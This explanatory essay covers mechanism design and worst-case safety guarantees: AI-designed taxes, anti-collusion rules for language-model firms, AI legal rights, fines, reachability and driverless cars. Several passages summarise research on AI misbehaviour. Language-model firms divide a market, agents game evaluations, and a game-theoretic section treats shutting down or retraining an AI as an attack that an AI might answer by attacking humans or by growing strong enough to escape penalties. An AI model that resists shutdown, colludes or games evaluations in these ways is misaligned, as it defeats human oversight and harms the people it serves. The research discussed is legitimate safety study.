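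In simulation, the learned taxes improved this trade-off by 16% over the baselines, which included a tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The learned taxes had a higher top rate and larger net subsidies for low incomes. Zheng and colleagues also tested a learned tax with people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In that test, it only matched the Saez formula on the trade-off, but it scored higher on a measure of welfare that gives more weight to people with low incomes.

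A later version, *The AI Economist* (2021), tested the method on a simple economy where the best tax is known from theory, and the simulated government found that tax. In the more complex economy, the workers learned to game the tax, but the learned schedule still did better than the baselines. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the reported gains over the Saez formula in a four-worker version were 8% on the welfare measure and 12% on equality multiplied by productivity. The survey adds that this ranking depends on the designer's choice of welfare measure and on workers responding only in ways the simulation includes. Real workers could also, for example, move abroad or vote the government out.

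In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Raphael Koster and colleagues had real people play a 10-round game. Players received unequal amounts of money and decided in each round how much to put into a public fund. The fund grew, and a redistribution rule determined how much each player got back. The researchers first measured how people contributed under three such rules.

To illustrate how the rules differ, suppose two players contribute to a fund that grows by 60%. One has 10 coins and contributes 5, while the other has 2 coins and contributes both. The fund grows from 7 coins to 11.2.

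- The strict egalitarian rule ignores contributions and pays each player 5.6.
- The libertarian rule pays in proportion to the coins contributed, so the richer player gets 8 and the poorer one 3.2.
- The liberal egalitarian rule pays in proportion to the share of the endowment contributed, so the richer player gets about 3.7 and the poorer one about 7.5.

Under the strict egalitarian rule, contributions fell over time. A player in a group of four who adds one coin to the shared fund gets back only 0.4 coins, so each player earns more by keeping the coin, even though everyone would be better off if all contributed. Koster and colleagues trained an AI system to design a rule that players would vote for. Its rule reduced the initial inequality and penalised players who contributed little of what they had, and it won a majority of votes against the alternatives. This is evidence that a designer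 can find rules that real people respond to and prefer. However, the players could do little except contribute or keep their coins, and they had no established customs that a new rule could disturb.

When the participants are AI agents, the simulation can contain the same kind of software as the real setting. *Institutional AI* (2026) tests rules meant to stop firms from dividing a market between them. Language models act as the firms in Cournot markets, where each firm chooses how much to sell and the price falls as the total rises. Suppose two firms can each sell two products at no cost, and the price of each product is 12 minus the total quantity sold. If both firms sell both products, each firm sells 4 units of each product at a price of 4 and earns 32. If each firm takes one product for itself, it sells 6 units at a price of 6 and earns 36, while buyers pay 50% more per unit.

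The experiment compared three regimes. One had no rules against collusion, another added a written prohibition to the models' instructions, and the third enforced published rules while the market was running and kept an append-only log. The models divided the market less under enforcement than under either of the other regimes. In the worked example, an expected penalty of more than 4 per round would make dividing the market less profitable than competing. Software can apply such a penalty far more reliably than the police at the crossing, because it can check every recorded sale.

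*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) uses an economic model to examine whether ordinary market prices can discipline AI agents without a special institution. In the model, agents can divert resources from useful work to raising a proxy score, for instance by gaming an evaluation. Agents that do this give up the income that useful work would have earned. But as agents divert more, they raise the probability of a loss that destroys part of the whole economy's production. This loss reduces firms' income more than it reduces the proxy score, so useful work becomes less attractive by comparison. Market discipline therefore weakens as diversion spreads.

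Simulated agents are good at exposing loopholes because they will try any permitted action that raises their reward. They can't reveal a response that the programmer left out. The simulated workers, for example, could not feel insulted by a tax or guilty about avoiding it. Language models may imitate such reactions because they learned from human writing, but this does not establish how strongly people would react. A designer could reasonably use a simulation to reject a bad rule for the crossing, but she would need evidence from walkers before adopting one.

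### Legal rights as a safety measure

Fines and enforced rules depend on an authority stronger than the people or machines it governs. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider AI systems that are roughly as capable as people, have goals that people did not intend, and might escape human control. They propose that the law let these systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. They aim to protect people, and their argument does not depend on whether the systems are conscious. Salib says on the AXRP podcast episode *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025) that how AIs treat people will depend significantly on how people treat them.

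They begin with current law, under which an AI system is its owner's property. Humans and AIs each choose between attacking the other side and ignoring it, and the payoffs for these choices are illustrative. An attack means any attempt to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals, so switching an AI off or retraining it counts as one.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
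| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AIs get a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and 0 by holding back. If humans hold back, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AIs in both cases, and the same is true for humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000, although each would get 3,000 if both held back.

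Legal duties would not help, because an AI that already expects its owner to shut it down has nothing more to lose from a penalty. Salib and Goldstein also reject a simple right not to be deleted. Under such a right, humans could still make AIs work for human goals. In their example, AIs that obey get 1,500 and humans get 3,500, so neither side gains by changing course. But the result is fragile. If a successful attack on a peaceful opponent is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans and AIs have only 3,999 to share when the AIs obey. The AIs need more than 1,000 to prefer obedience to attack, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AIs alone, so no division satisfies both.

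Trade can satisfy both sides because it creates new value to share. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and each side would value what it gets more than what it gives up. Without enforceable contracts, each side does best by taking the goods and giving nothing in return. In Salib and Goldstein's numbers, each then gets a payoff of 1, whereas a court that makes cheating unprofitable lets each get 3. Humans and AIs could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, because the winner would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts, which the parties can make repeatedly. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could get from an attack.

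Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than immediate ones. They write in a note that including it would generally just mean more rounds of trade, but sometimes no number of rounds is enough. If each side values a gain in the next round at a fraction δ of the same gain now, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ). This exceeds the 5,000 from a successful attack only if δ is above 0.9994. At δ = 0.999, for example, endless trade is worth only 3,000. Larger or more frequent trades would make the condition easier to meet. Salib and Goldstein say their numbers are schematic, but the case for peace depends on how patient both sides are.

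Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack remains an equilibrium even when trade is worth more than attack. Each side wants to trade if the other will trade, and to attack if the other will attack. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or assurance game. How confident a player must be before choosing trade depends on the value of trade. If trade is worth 5,001 to each side, a player should choose it only when at least 99.9% sure the other will too. If it is worth 10,000, a confidence of one in six is enough. Salib and Goldstein argue that humans should grant the rights early, before AIs are dangerous, because giving up free labour would be a costly and therefore believable sign of peaceful intent.

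*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) discusses a proposal to model relations between humans and AIs as an assurance game from the start. In such a game, each side already gains more from mutual cooperation than from dominance, and rights would serve mainly to build trust. The paper also describes single-turn games as too simple for the situation. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other models are possible, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve.

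Their argument also requires humans to have something to sell. They rely on comparative advantage, and give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Doing them would lose her $500 of income, so she gains by paying an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long. An AI that is better than people at everything might hire them for the same reason. Salib and Goldstein accept that this fails if the AI has no better use for its time, or if keeping people alive uses up something the AI needs more, such as energy.

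They also accept that an AI could use its rights to become rich, then powerful, and finally strong enough to attack without risk. They would therefore attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on improving its own capabilities without human oversight. Penalties can work on an AI that has property to lose, which is a different approach from training it to obey the law. But the duties have to hold for as long as the AI has a reason to break them, and it would gain most from a breach that put it beyond the reach of any penalty. *Against Coercion* (2026), which would give AIs ownership of their own model weights and computing resources, considers the related objection that a superintelligent AI might join a social contract only while it is weak. It replies that AIs would also want the contract to protect them from one another. But an AI much stronger than all the others would have less need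 for that protection, and so less reason to stay in the contract.

Some experts object that giving AIs rights would make it illegal to shut them down. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that the law already balances rights against one another and allows authorities to override them after due process, so it could permit the shutdown of an AI that has rights. This may settle the legal question, but shutting an AI down counts as an attack in Salib and Goldstein's game, so rights do little to reduce an AI's reasons for striking first if it expects courts to approve shutdowns readily. Salib and Goldstein also want humans to keep some means of shutting AIs down, even an unreliable one, so that AIs still stand to lose from conflict. The law would therefore have to make shutdown likely after an AI does something dangerous and unlikely otherwise.

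A more basic difficulty is deciding who holds the rights. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that law can give AI agents incentives only if people can identify distinct agents with stable, coherent goals. A program that can copy itself a million times might be one agent or a million, and a fine on one copy may not matter to the others. Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as a single player and leave the question open. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) also makes personhood something to design, since it regards personhood as a social technology, but its aim is to settle conflicts between humans. It would have people decide case by case which obligations to confer on an AI.

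No one has tested the proposal on the systems it is meant for. Salib and Goldstein cite evidence about people, including a randomised trial in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. The trial supports the general idea that trade can reduce hostility, but its participants were humans who already had a state and courts.

### When a fine displaces a norm

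All these designs assume that a new incentive adds to the reasons people already have. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) tested this in *A Fine is a Price* at day-care centres in Israel, where a teacher had to stay after closing time when parents arrived late. According to a summary by Zviran, an Israeli consultancy, the study took place in Haifa and lasted 20 weeks. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals, which averaged about eight per week at each centre. The centres then began fining parents 10 shekels for coming more than 10 minutes late. Late arrivals rose steadily to about double. The centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week, but lateness did not fall.

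The usual explanation, which Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues describe in their replication project *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, is that parents came to see the fine as the price of extra care, and this displaced their earlier reasons for being on time. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that a penalty can change what people know. Before the fine, parents could not be sure what would happen if they were often late, but afterwards they knew it would cost them 10 shekels.

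The same thing could happen at the crossing. Suppose that, with ordinary traffic and no fine, a walker's expected injury cost is $0.80 and her shame at walking on red adds $0.30. Crossing costs her $1.10 and saves her $1, so she waits. The city then adds a $10 fine, which the police impose 1% of the time. If she now regards crossing as something she can pay for, the shame disappears and her cost falls to 0.80 + 0.10 = $0.90, so the fine leads her to cross. If the city abolishes the fine and the shame does not return, her cost is $0.80 and she keeps crossing. At the same 1% enforcement rate, the city would then need a fine of more than $20 to make her wait, which she originally did without a fine.

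Defenders of incentive design can best reply that the day-care centres used a bad mechanism. The ten-shekel fine was small, and the centres did not account for the parents' sense of obligation, which was already the main reason they came on time. A designer who models that sense of obligation, and how a fine would affect it, might choose a fine large enough to deter lateness without it, or no fine at all. She could also strengthen the norm directly, as the army does when it trains gunners in loyalty. On this view, the experiment even supports the case for design, because a small change in the rules had a large effect on behaviour.

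This reply is right that the result does not rule out designing social rules, or even using fines. But the designer would need to know how much shame or guilt contributes to present behaviour and how a new rule will affect it, and people seldom learn either until they try the rule. If parents took the fine to mean that nothing worse would happen, a harsher penalty could correct that belief, but it might not bring back a lost sense of obligation. And since lateness stayed high after the fine ended, a designer can't assume that withdrawing a failed rule will restore the old conditions. A city could limit the damage by trying a fine at one crossing first and counting the people who walk on red before, during and after the trial.

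## Taking social behaviour as given: worst-case guarantees

A carmaker can't fine pedestrians who cross against the light or shorten their wait for it to change, so it has to build a car that copes with them. Control engineers can do this without predicting what any particular person will do. They assume limits on how people might move, then prove that the car can avoid a crash even under the worst behaviour within those limits. Dean and colleagues link this approach to the idea that law or custom puts some behaviour beyond the designer's reach, but the mathematics depends only on the limits, which somebody has to choose.

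### Working backwards from a crash

The best-known version of the method is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, named after the type of equation it uses. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a game between two players. The pedestrian crossing can be treated as such a game.

The *state* x is a list of numbers that describes the situation at one moment. Three numbers are enough here: the car's distance from the line along which a pedestrian would cross, the car's speed, and the pedestrian's distance from the car's lane. The *control* a is what the car can do, such as brake at up to 5 metres per second squared or accelerate at up to 2. The *disturbance* b is what the designer doesn't choose, here the pedestrian's speed and direction. A physical model, ẋ = f(x, a, b), gives the rate at which the state changes. The engineer also defines a *target set* of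 states that count as failures. At the crossing, these are the states in which the pedestrian is in the lane while any part of the car is on her line.

The engineer then describes the target set with a function g(x), which is zero or negative inside the set and positive outside it. The distance to the nearest failure will do. Player 1, the car, tries to make g as large as possible by the end of a fixed period, and Player 2, the pedestrian, tries to make it as small as possible. The value V(x, t) is the result when both play as well as they can from state x at time t. It satisfies

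∂V/∂t + max over a, min over b of [∇V · f(x, a, b)] = 0,

with V equal to g at the end of the period. The expression in brackets is the rate at which the car's and pedestrian's movements change the safety margin. The engineer knows V at the end and solves the equation backwards in time.

Where V is zero or negative, the pedestrian can cause a failure at the end of the period whatever the car does. These states form the *backward reachable set*. To rule out earlier failures as well, a safety engineer can use a similar equation to find the *backward reachable tube*, which contains every state from which the pedestrian can force a failure at some point during the period.

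The solution also provides a safety controller, which in each state picks the control a that maximises the bracketed expression against the worst b. According to *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026), a system that starts outside the tube stays safe as long as it applies this control at the tube's boundary. Elsewhere, the ordinary driving software can set the car's speed freely.

Player 2 has an advantage in this game because it can respond instantly to whatever Player 1 does. Bansal and colleagues explain that real disturbances need not react in this way. The guarantee still has to cover the pedestrian's worst possible movement for any choice the car makes.

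Suppose that the car is 10 metres from the line and travelling at 10 metres per second, and ignore its response time. If it brakes fully, it stops in 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres, which is just enough. If it doesn't brake now, it can only avoid a crash by clearing the line before the pedestrian reaches the lane. The car is 5 metres long, so it has to travel 15 metres. Accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, it needs a time t such that

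10t + t² = 15,

which gives about 1.32 seconds. A pedestrian who walks at 1.5 metres per second covers 2 metres in that time. The car can therefore keep going if she is more than 2 metres from the lane, and otherwise it must brake. If she might run at 3 metres per second, the car must brake whenever she is within 4 metres.

### How caution can stop the car

The engineer chooses the limit on pedestrian speed, such as 1.5 or 3 metres per second, by deciding what people at a crossing might do. Nothing about the car determines this limit, so the disturbance set contains the proof's assumptions about other people. Most pedestrians walk, some run for a bus, and a sprinter can reach 10 metres per second. If the limit were 10 metres per second, the car would have to brake for anyone within 13 metres of its lane.

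The car would then have trouble setting off again. From a standstill at the line, it needs about 2.2 seconds to move its own length, and in that time a person running at 3 metres per second covers 6.7 metres. The controller can't let the car move until nobody is that close to the lane. On a busy pavement this might never happen, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. The proof remains valid, but a parked car would also meet the requirement.

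The target set can also contain a social rule. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, two aircraft count as unsafe when they come within five miles of each other horizontally, because the US Federal Aviation Administration requires that distance. Aircraft five miles apart are still far from colliding, but the calculation takes the margin the regulator chose as given.

Computing power also limits how many people the model can include. The standard method divides the range of each number in the state into steps and calculates V for every combination. With 100 steps per number, the crossing has a million combinations. Each extra pedestrian adds at least one number, so four pedestrians would require at least a trillion. Bansal and colleagues describe ways to split some large problems into smaller ones, but the computation required is still a reason for engineers to keep their models of people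 simple.

### A reasonable worst case

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, propose a way to keep the safety proof without leaving the car unable to move. The three worked at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. They point out that no car can rule out every crash. For example, a car surrounded by motorway traffic can't prevent a neighbouring car from swerving into it. They therefore aim for a car that never *causes* a crash.

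The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model is a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A driver who prepared for the most extreme behaviour of everyone nearby could not drive at all, so people assume a reasonable worst case instead, and RSS expresses those assumptions as numbers.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also argue that test driving can't replace such a model. They put the rate of fatal crashes at about one per million hours of human driving, and expect society to demand that machines be a thousand times safer. Showing statistically that a machine meets that standard would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and engineers would have to start again whenever they changed the planning software. Simulation doesn't solve the problem, because a new version might confuse human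 drivers by behaving oddly, and the simulator might not include their reaction.

RSS starts from five common-sense rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind and taking care where visibility is poor. For the first rule, the model gives a minimum distance between a car and the one ahead. It assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it reasonably might, while the rear car accelerates throughout its response time and only then brakes. The distance is

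d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B,

or zero if the result is negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is its greatest acceleration during that time, and b is the braking it then guarantees. B is the hardest braking that it expects from the car in front. The first three terms add up to the distance that the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance that the front car covers while stopping.

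Suppose that both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared and guaranteed braking of 4. If the front car may brake at 8, then

d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres.

If the rear car assumes that the front car won't brake harder than 6, the last term grows to 33.3 and the distance shrinks to 32.0 metres.

The cars and the road are the same in both cases, so the extra 8.4 metres come from a different assumption about what one driver may expect of another, which is a social convention expressed as a parameter. With cars 5 metres long, a lane can carry about 1,590 of them an hour at the larger gap and 1,940 at the smaller one. If B is infinite, each car must treat the one ahead as already stationary. The gap is then 65.4 metres, and the lane carries about 1,020 cars an hour.

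Choosing the smaller gap is also risky. If a car follows at 32.0 metres and the car ahead brakes at 8, the rear car can hit it at about 8.2 metres per second (29 km/h). The deduction is still correct, but its assumption about braking was false. B also affects who is to blame. RSS holds a driver responsible for a crash if she fails to respond as the model requires, and braking harder than B is one such failure, so the same emergency stop could be proper with B set to 8 and improper with B set to 6.

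The safety proof works by induction. A car starts at a safe distance. When the gap first becomes too small, the car must respond within time ρ and then brake at the guaranteed rate. The formula ensures that it has enough room to stop, so it either regains a safe distance or comes to a halt, and the argument repeats. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checks RSS for movement along the lane with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with physical motion. Such a proof can eliminate mistakes in the reasoning, but it can't show whether drivers brake at 6 or 8 m/s².

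RSS is also meant to permit assertive driving and forbid aggressive driving. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) calls this distinction fundamentally social, because it depends on what a society accepts. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the norms behind the duty of care change over time and become clearer through court cases. They want regulators to set the parameters, since these determine what drivers may assume about one another. RSS therefore takes behaviour as given but relies on a public authority to decide which behaviour counts as reasonable. A published limit might then influence how manufacturers program their cars to brake, which would make braking behaviour partly a design variable.

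The engineering association IEEE took up part of this task in IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022. For a set of common driving situations, it lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour that a safety model must consider, such as how hard the car ahead might brake. This makes it harder to leave a social dynamic unmodelled, but developers and regulators still choose the limits. A developer who follows the standard has to account for braking, but could set the limit at either 6 or 8.

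### Two collisions with pedestrians

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict her path. The Board also found that the system's design made no allowance for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

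The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second, so it was roughly 110 metres away when it first detected her. A car that responds within half a second and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 + 40 = 50 metres to stop from that speed. A controller that assumed anything near the road might enter the lane at walking pace would have had room to stop. People's habit of crossing between crosswalks was an unmodelled dynamic in Uber's design. Worst-case methods should prevent this sort of omission, because an assumed limit on an object's speed can apply however the software classifies the object.

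These methods would not have solved every problem in Tempe. A reachability controller chooses its action based on the state, so it needs a reasonably accurate position and speed for each object. Uber's software kept losing track of Herzberg's movement. Uber had also programmed the car to delay emergency braking by one second to avoid violent manoeuvres after false alarms, and a more cautious car would have braked unnecessarily more often.

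Uber also relied on the assumption that the operator in the driver's seat would step in. The Board found that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk among the contributing factors.

A collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 raises a different difficulty. A driverless Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school during the morning drop-off. The child suffered minor injuries. Waymo said that its car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact. It also said that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour. The comparison depends on that model and assumes that the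 human driver would have approached at the same speed.

By a rough calculation, a car that brakes from 17 to 6 miles per hour could have stopped completely in the same distance, with the same braking, if it had started at √(17² − 6²), or about 16 miles per hour. If the child had appeared closer to the car, even 10 miles per hour might have been too fast. The engineer therefore has to decide how close to a parked vehicle a hidden child might run out. If the engineer assumes that a child could run out anywhere at any moment, the car has to crawl past every parked vehicle. The US road safety regulator opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough, given that it was near a school at drop-off time with children about. The answer depends on what a driver should reasonably expect on that street at that hour.

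The law can also change what counts as reasonable. Since 2023, police in California may stop people for crossing outside a crosswalk or against a signal only when there is an immediate danger of a collision. New York City passed a law in 2024 that legalised both kinds of crossing, although people who cross outside a crosswalk must still give way to traffic. These changes don't affect a proof based on pedestrians' top speed, since people can move no faster than before. But an engineer who had assumed that people wait for green because the traffic code requires it would have lost even that justification. A model that assigns blame, as RSS does, may also need new rules for these places.

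### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) also proposes worst-case guarantees, for AI systems in general. The family of approaches it calls "guaranteed safe AI" has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces either a proof that the system meets the specification in the modelled world or a bound on the probability that it fails to. For the reachability controller, these components would be the equations of motion with their limits, the target set, and the calculation of the tube.

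Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide enough assurance for powerful AI. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, for example, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also mention that people may drive more aggressively around automated cars as they get used to the cars, which would undermine a safety record collected earlier. The same change would undermine a world model based on the earlier behaviour.

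Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would offer if it worked. Level 0 has no explicit model, and assumptions about the world are hidden in the training data. Level 1 is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect. Level 3 is a model of causes and probabilities that human experts have fully checked, and Level 4 is a model proved to agree with the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. One system can mix levels. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that engineers might want Level 5 for sensors, but say engineers won't be able to use such rigour for social phenomena.

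One of their examples is a driverless car. Its world model includes other road users, the weather, and people's preferences and objectives. As the car drives, monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over, which enforces fewer safety rules and relies on weaker assumptions about the surroundings. At the crossing, a monitor might detect that people have begun stepping out less than 20 metres from the car, and slow it down.

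### Whether a world model can contain people and institutions

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is highly accurate and easy to interpret, since an accurate one would amount to an artificial general intelligence. They propose *nondeterminism* instead. The world model specifies a set of possible behaviours for each person, without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier checks that the system is safe under every one. This set plays the same role as the disturbance set, but it has to cover a much larger range of human actions.

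Suppose the agent that buys office supplies must not spend more than 1,000 euros without a recorded approval. An engineer may be able to prove from the software alone that the agent will comply, because the software can enforce this limit whatever the employees do. But now suppose the agent must never pay a fraudster. If the world model allows the approver to accept any request and the fraudster to present any document, the verifier will always find a case in which the fraud succeeds, unless the agent never pays anybody.

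To prove that a working agent is safe, the engineers have to narrow the set. They might assume that the approver rejects every seller missing from the official company register, and that the register contains no false companies. The first assumption is about a person who may be reviewing her fiftieth order of the day, and the second is about how a public institution and its staff behave. The engineers can write both assumptions into a world model, but the proof gives no evidence that either is true.

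Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. The first is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the probability that it is wrong is at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps will hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this bound is 99.9% for an error rate of one in a million, but only 37% for one in a thousand. The bound shows how weak the guarantee is, provided that somebody can estimate ε. Engineers can test a brake thousands of times, but they have far less evidence for estimating how often a model of public reactions will be wrong.

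Their second reply is that the most worrying AI systems are supposed to carry out complicated plans reliably, and if an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This counts somewhat against the claim that such models are impossible in principle. However, an AI might need to predict only a few people to carry out one plan, whereas the safety model must cover everything relevant that the AI might do. The AI's predictions may also be in a form that nobody can check.

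Finally, they argue that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model makes these beliefs explicit. This is correct, and Zave and Jackson saw the same advantage in writing down domain assumptions. But it is a better argument for using world models than for using the word "guaranteed", because people who see only the word may not realise that the guarantee depends on how an approver or a registry behaves.

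*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an online post, answers objections from writers such as Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds. It presents the approach as suited to AI systems that may be unsafe to interact with directly because they could model and exploit human psychology. A commenter on the post asks how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, meaning a set of behaviours certain to include everything a person might do. The commenter also asks how much economically valuable work would remain if such AI were limited to tasks that engineers can formally verify.

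A sound set is easy to produce, since "people may do anything" is one, but it is hard to find one narrow enough to be useful. Another comment on the post dismisses this as infeasible, and adds that monitoring a system while it runs is an excellent idea but would be pointless if its designers had a guarantee. The second part of this criticism is weaker, because the guarantee holds only while its assumptions do, and a monitor can check those assumptions. A further comment broadly accepts the criticism but says part of the plan is worth saving, particularly the use of AI to improve software security.

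### The Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's largest test of these ideas has moved in that direction. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body, is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, a programme that began in 2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper" that would let powerful AI act only through verified channels, and to demonstrate it in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials.

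According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency has dropped the planned second phase of those demonstrations and made cybersecurity the main focus. It also cancelled a separate £18 million effort to develop the machine learning for the gatekeeper, and put the money towards mathematical tools that let AI agents write and check proofs. Nora Ammann took over as programme director from Dalrymple, who became technical advisor. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that the programme changed course because AI progressed faster than expected and international agreement on a gatekeeper became less likely.

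ARIA's current call for proposals for the programme invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, under clearly stated assumptions about what attackers can do. A separate team then tries to break each system. In the proofs, people are mostly attackers with certain technical powers, so the engineers don't have to model why someone attacks or how a community's habits will change. An attacker who persuades an employee to hand over a password may fall outside the assumptions.

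ARIA doesn't give the difficulty of modelling people as a reason for the change, so the change is not evidence that modelling them is impossible. Ammann still lists epidemics, transport and the wider economy among possible later applications. She writes that for scientific models of such subjects, where causes are uncertain, it may be necessary to verify consistency instead of correctness. A consistent model of an epidemic contains no contradictions, but people could still respond to a lockdown in a way it doesn't allow for.

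The programme also includes work on what it calls sociotechnical integration. By April 2025, ARIA was funding six teams for this, with members from economics, law, policy, the social sciences and philosophy. Ammann's thesis lists three main concerns. The first is how people with different preferences can agree on acceptable risks, which the engineers then write into a specification. The second is how a proof can be useful outside the organisation that made it. A regulator, for instance, needs good reason to believe that a company's proof applies to the system the company actually runs, and may need to check this without seeing confidential data. The third is which institutions could keep the technology accountable and open to challenge after its release. In this work, people mainly decide what the engineers should prove and whether to trust the result. Whoever builds the world model still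 has to predict how people will behave.

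## When people change in response to the system

A worst-case proof may fail once the car is in service if it relies on a habit, such as pedestrians keeping 20 metres clear in front of a moving car. The Changing Lanes newsletter article *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* describes behaviour on city streets as a product of law, custom and risk, and a car that always stops removes most of the risk.

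### Pedestrians and cautious cars

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) treats an encounter between a pedestrian and a car as a game of chicken, in which each would rather go first but both do worst if neither gives way. Suppose that going first saves a pedestrian time worth $1, and that being hit would cost her $10,000. She gains by stepping out only if the chance that the driver fails to stop is below about one in 10,000. A human driver could be drunk or looking at a phone, so she waits.

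UC Santa Cruz's *driving change* describes a model by Millard-Ball in which a pedestrian gives way to a conventional car but not to a self-driving one, because she knows the self-driving car will obey the law and has no drunk or distracted driver. It also reports that he thinks this could encourage neighbourhoods built around walking, but could hold back the adoption of self-driving cars by slowing them in city traffic.

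The model assumes that people trust the car to stop. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026), 27 people each made 20 crossings in front of a real autonomous vehicle. The car hit nobody, but the experimenters had to use a manual emergency stop three times. In the best fit of a game-theoretic model to the crossings, a collision was only as bad for pedestrians as losing 3 seconds. People who expected to be hurt would hardly treat one so lightly. Some participants said that they were testing the person at the emergency stop, and would have been less aggressive if nobody had been there. The experiment shows how people behave when they feel safe, but they felt safe partly because of a human operator, whom an ordinary driverless car wouldn't have.

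Drivers also seem to change their behavior around autonomous cars. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) reviews several earlier measurements. In a field experiment, Soni and colleagues found that drivers accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely when interacting with an autonomous vehicle, and concluded that the drivers were exploiting its defensive style. Two other teams found that people follow autonomous cars more closely than human-driven ones. Close following alone is weaker evidence of exploitation, since a driver might also do it because the car ahead brakes smoothly.

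Some evidence on pedestrians points the other way. *Wait or cross?* (2026) lists a virtual-reality experiment in France in which 60 people hesitated longer before crossing in front of an autonomous vehicle. However, they accepted shorter gaps when an autonomous car gave way in the near lane while a conventional car approached in the far lane, so one car's caution may expose pedestrians to danger from another. The paper also lists an Australian survey of 493 people, who were more willing to make risky crossings in front of autonomous cars. But in another survey, *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving*, respondents were more careful around automated vehicles in two of three scenarios. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) also found that pedestrians yielded more to autonomous vehicles, though in encounters generated by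 a learned model. It suggests unfamiliarity as one possible reason.

If unfamiliarity explains the caution, the caution should wear off, but a comparison made at one moment can't show whether it does. The best evidence of change over time comes from people inside the cars. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* cites four-week trials on limited-access roads, in which drivers using partial automation became more likely each week to be distracted or to take their hands off the wheel. The trials used 2017 systems, and newer cars monitor their drivers differently. But the trend matters for any safety argument that relies on a person to step in, because a first-day test would have overstated how well the person does this.

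One anecdote shows what confident exploitation can look like. In January, a man in San Francisco punched the windows of a Waymo for six minutes while three passengers sat inside, according to SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026). The car drove off only once he had moved far enough away.

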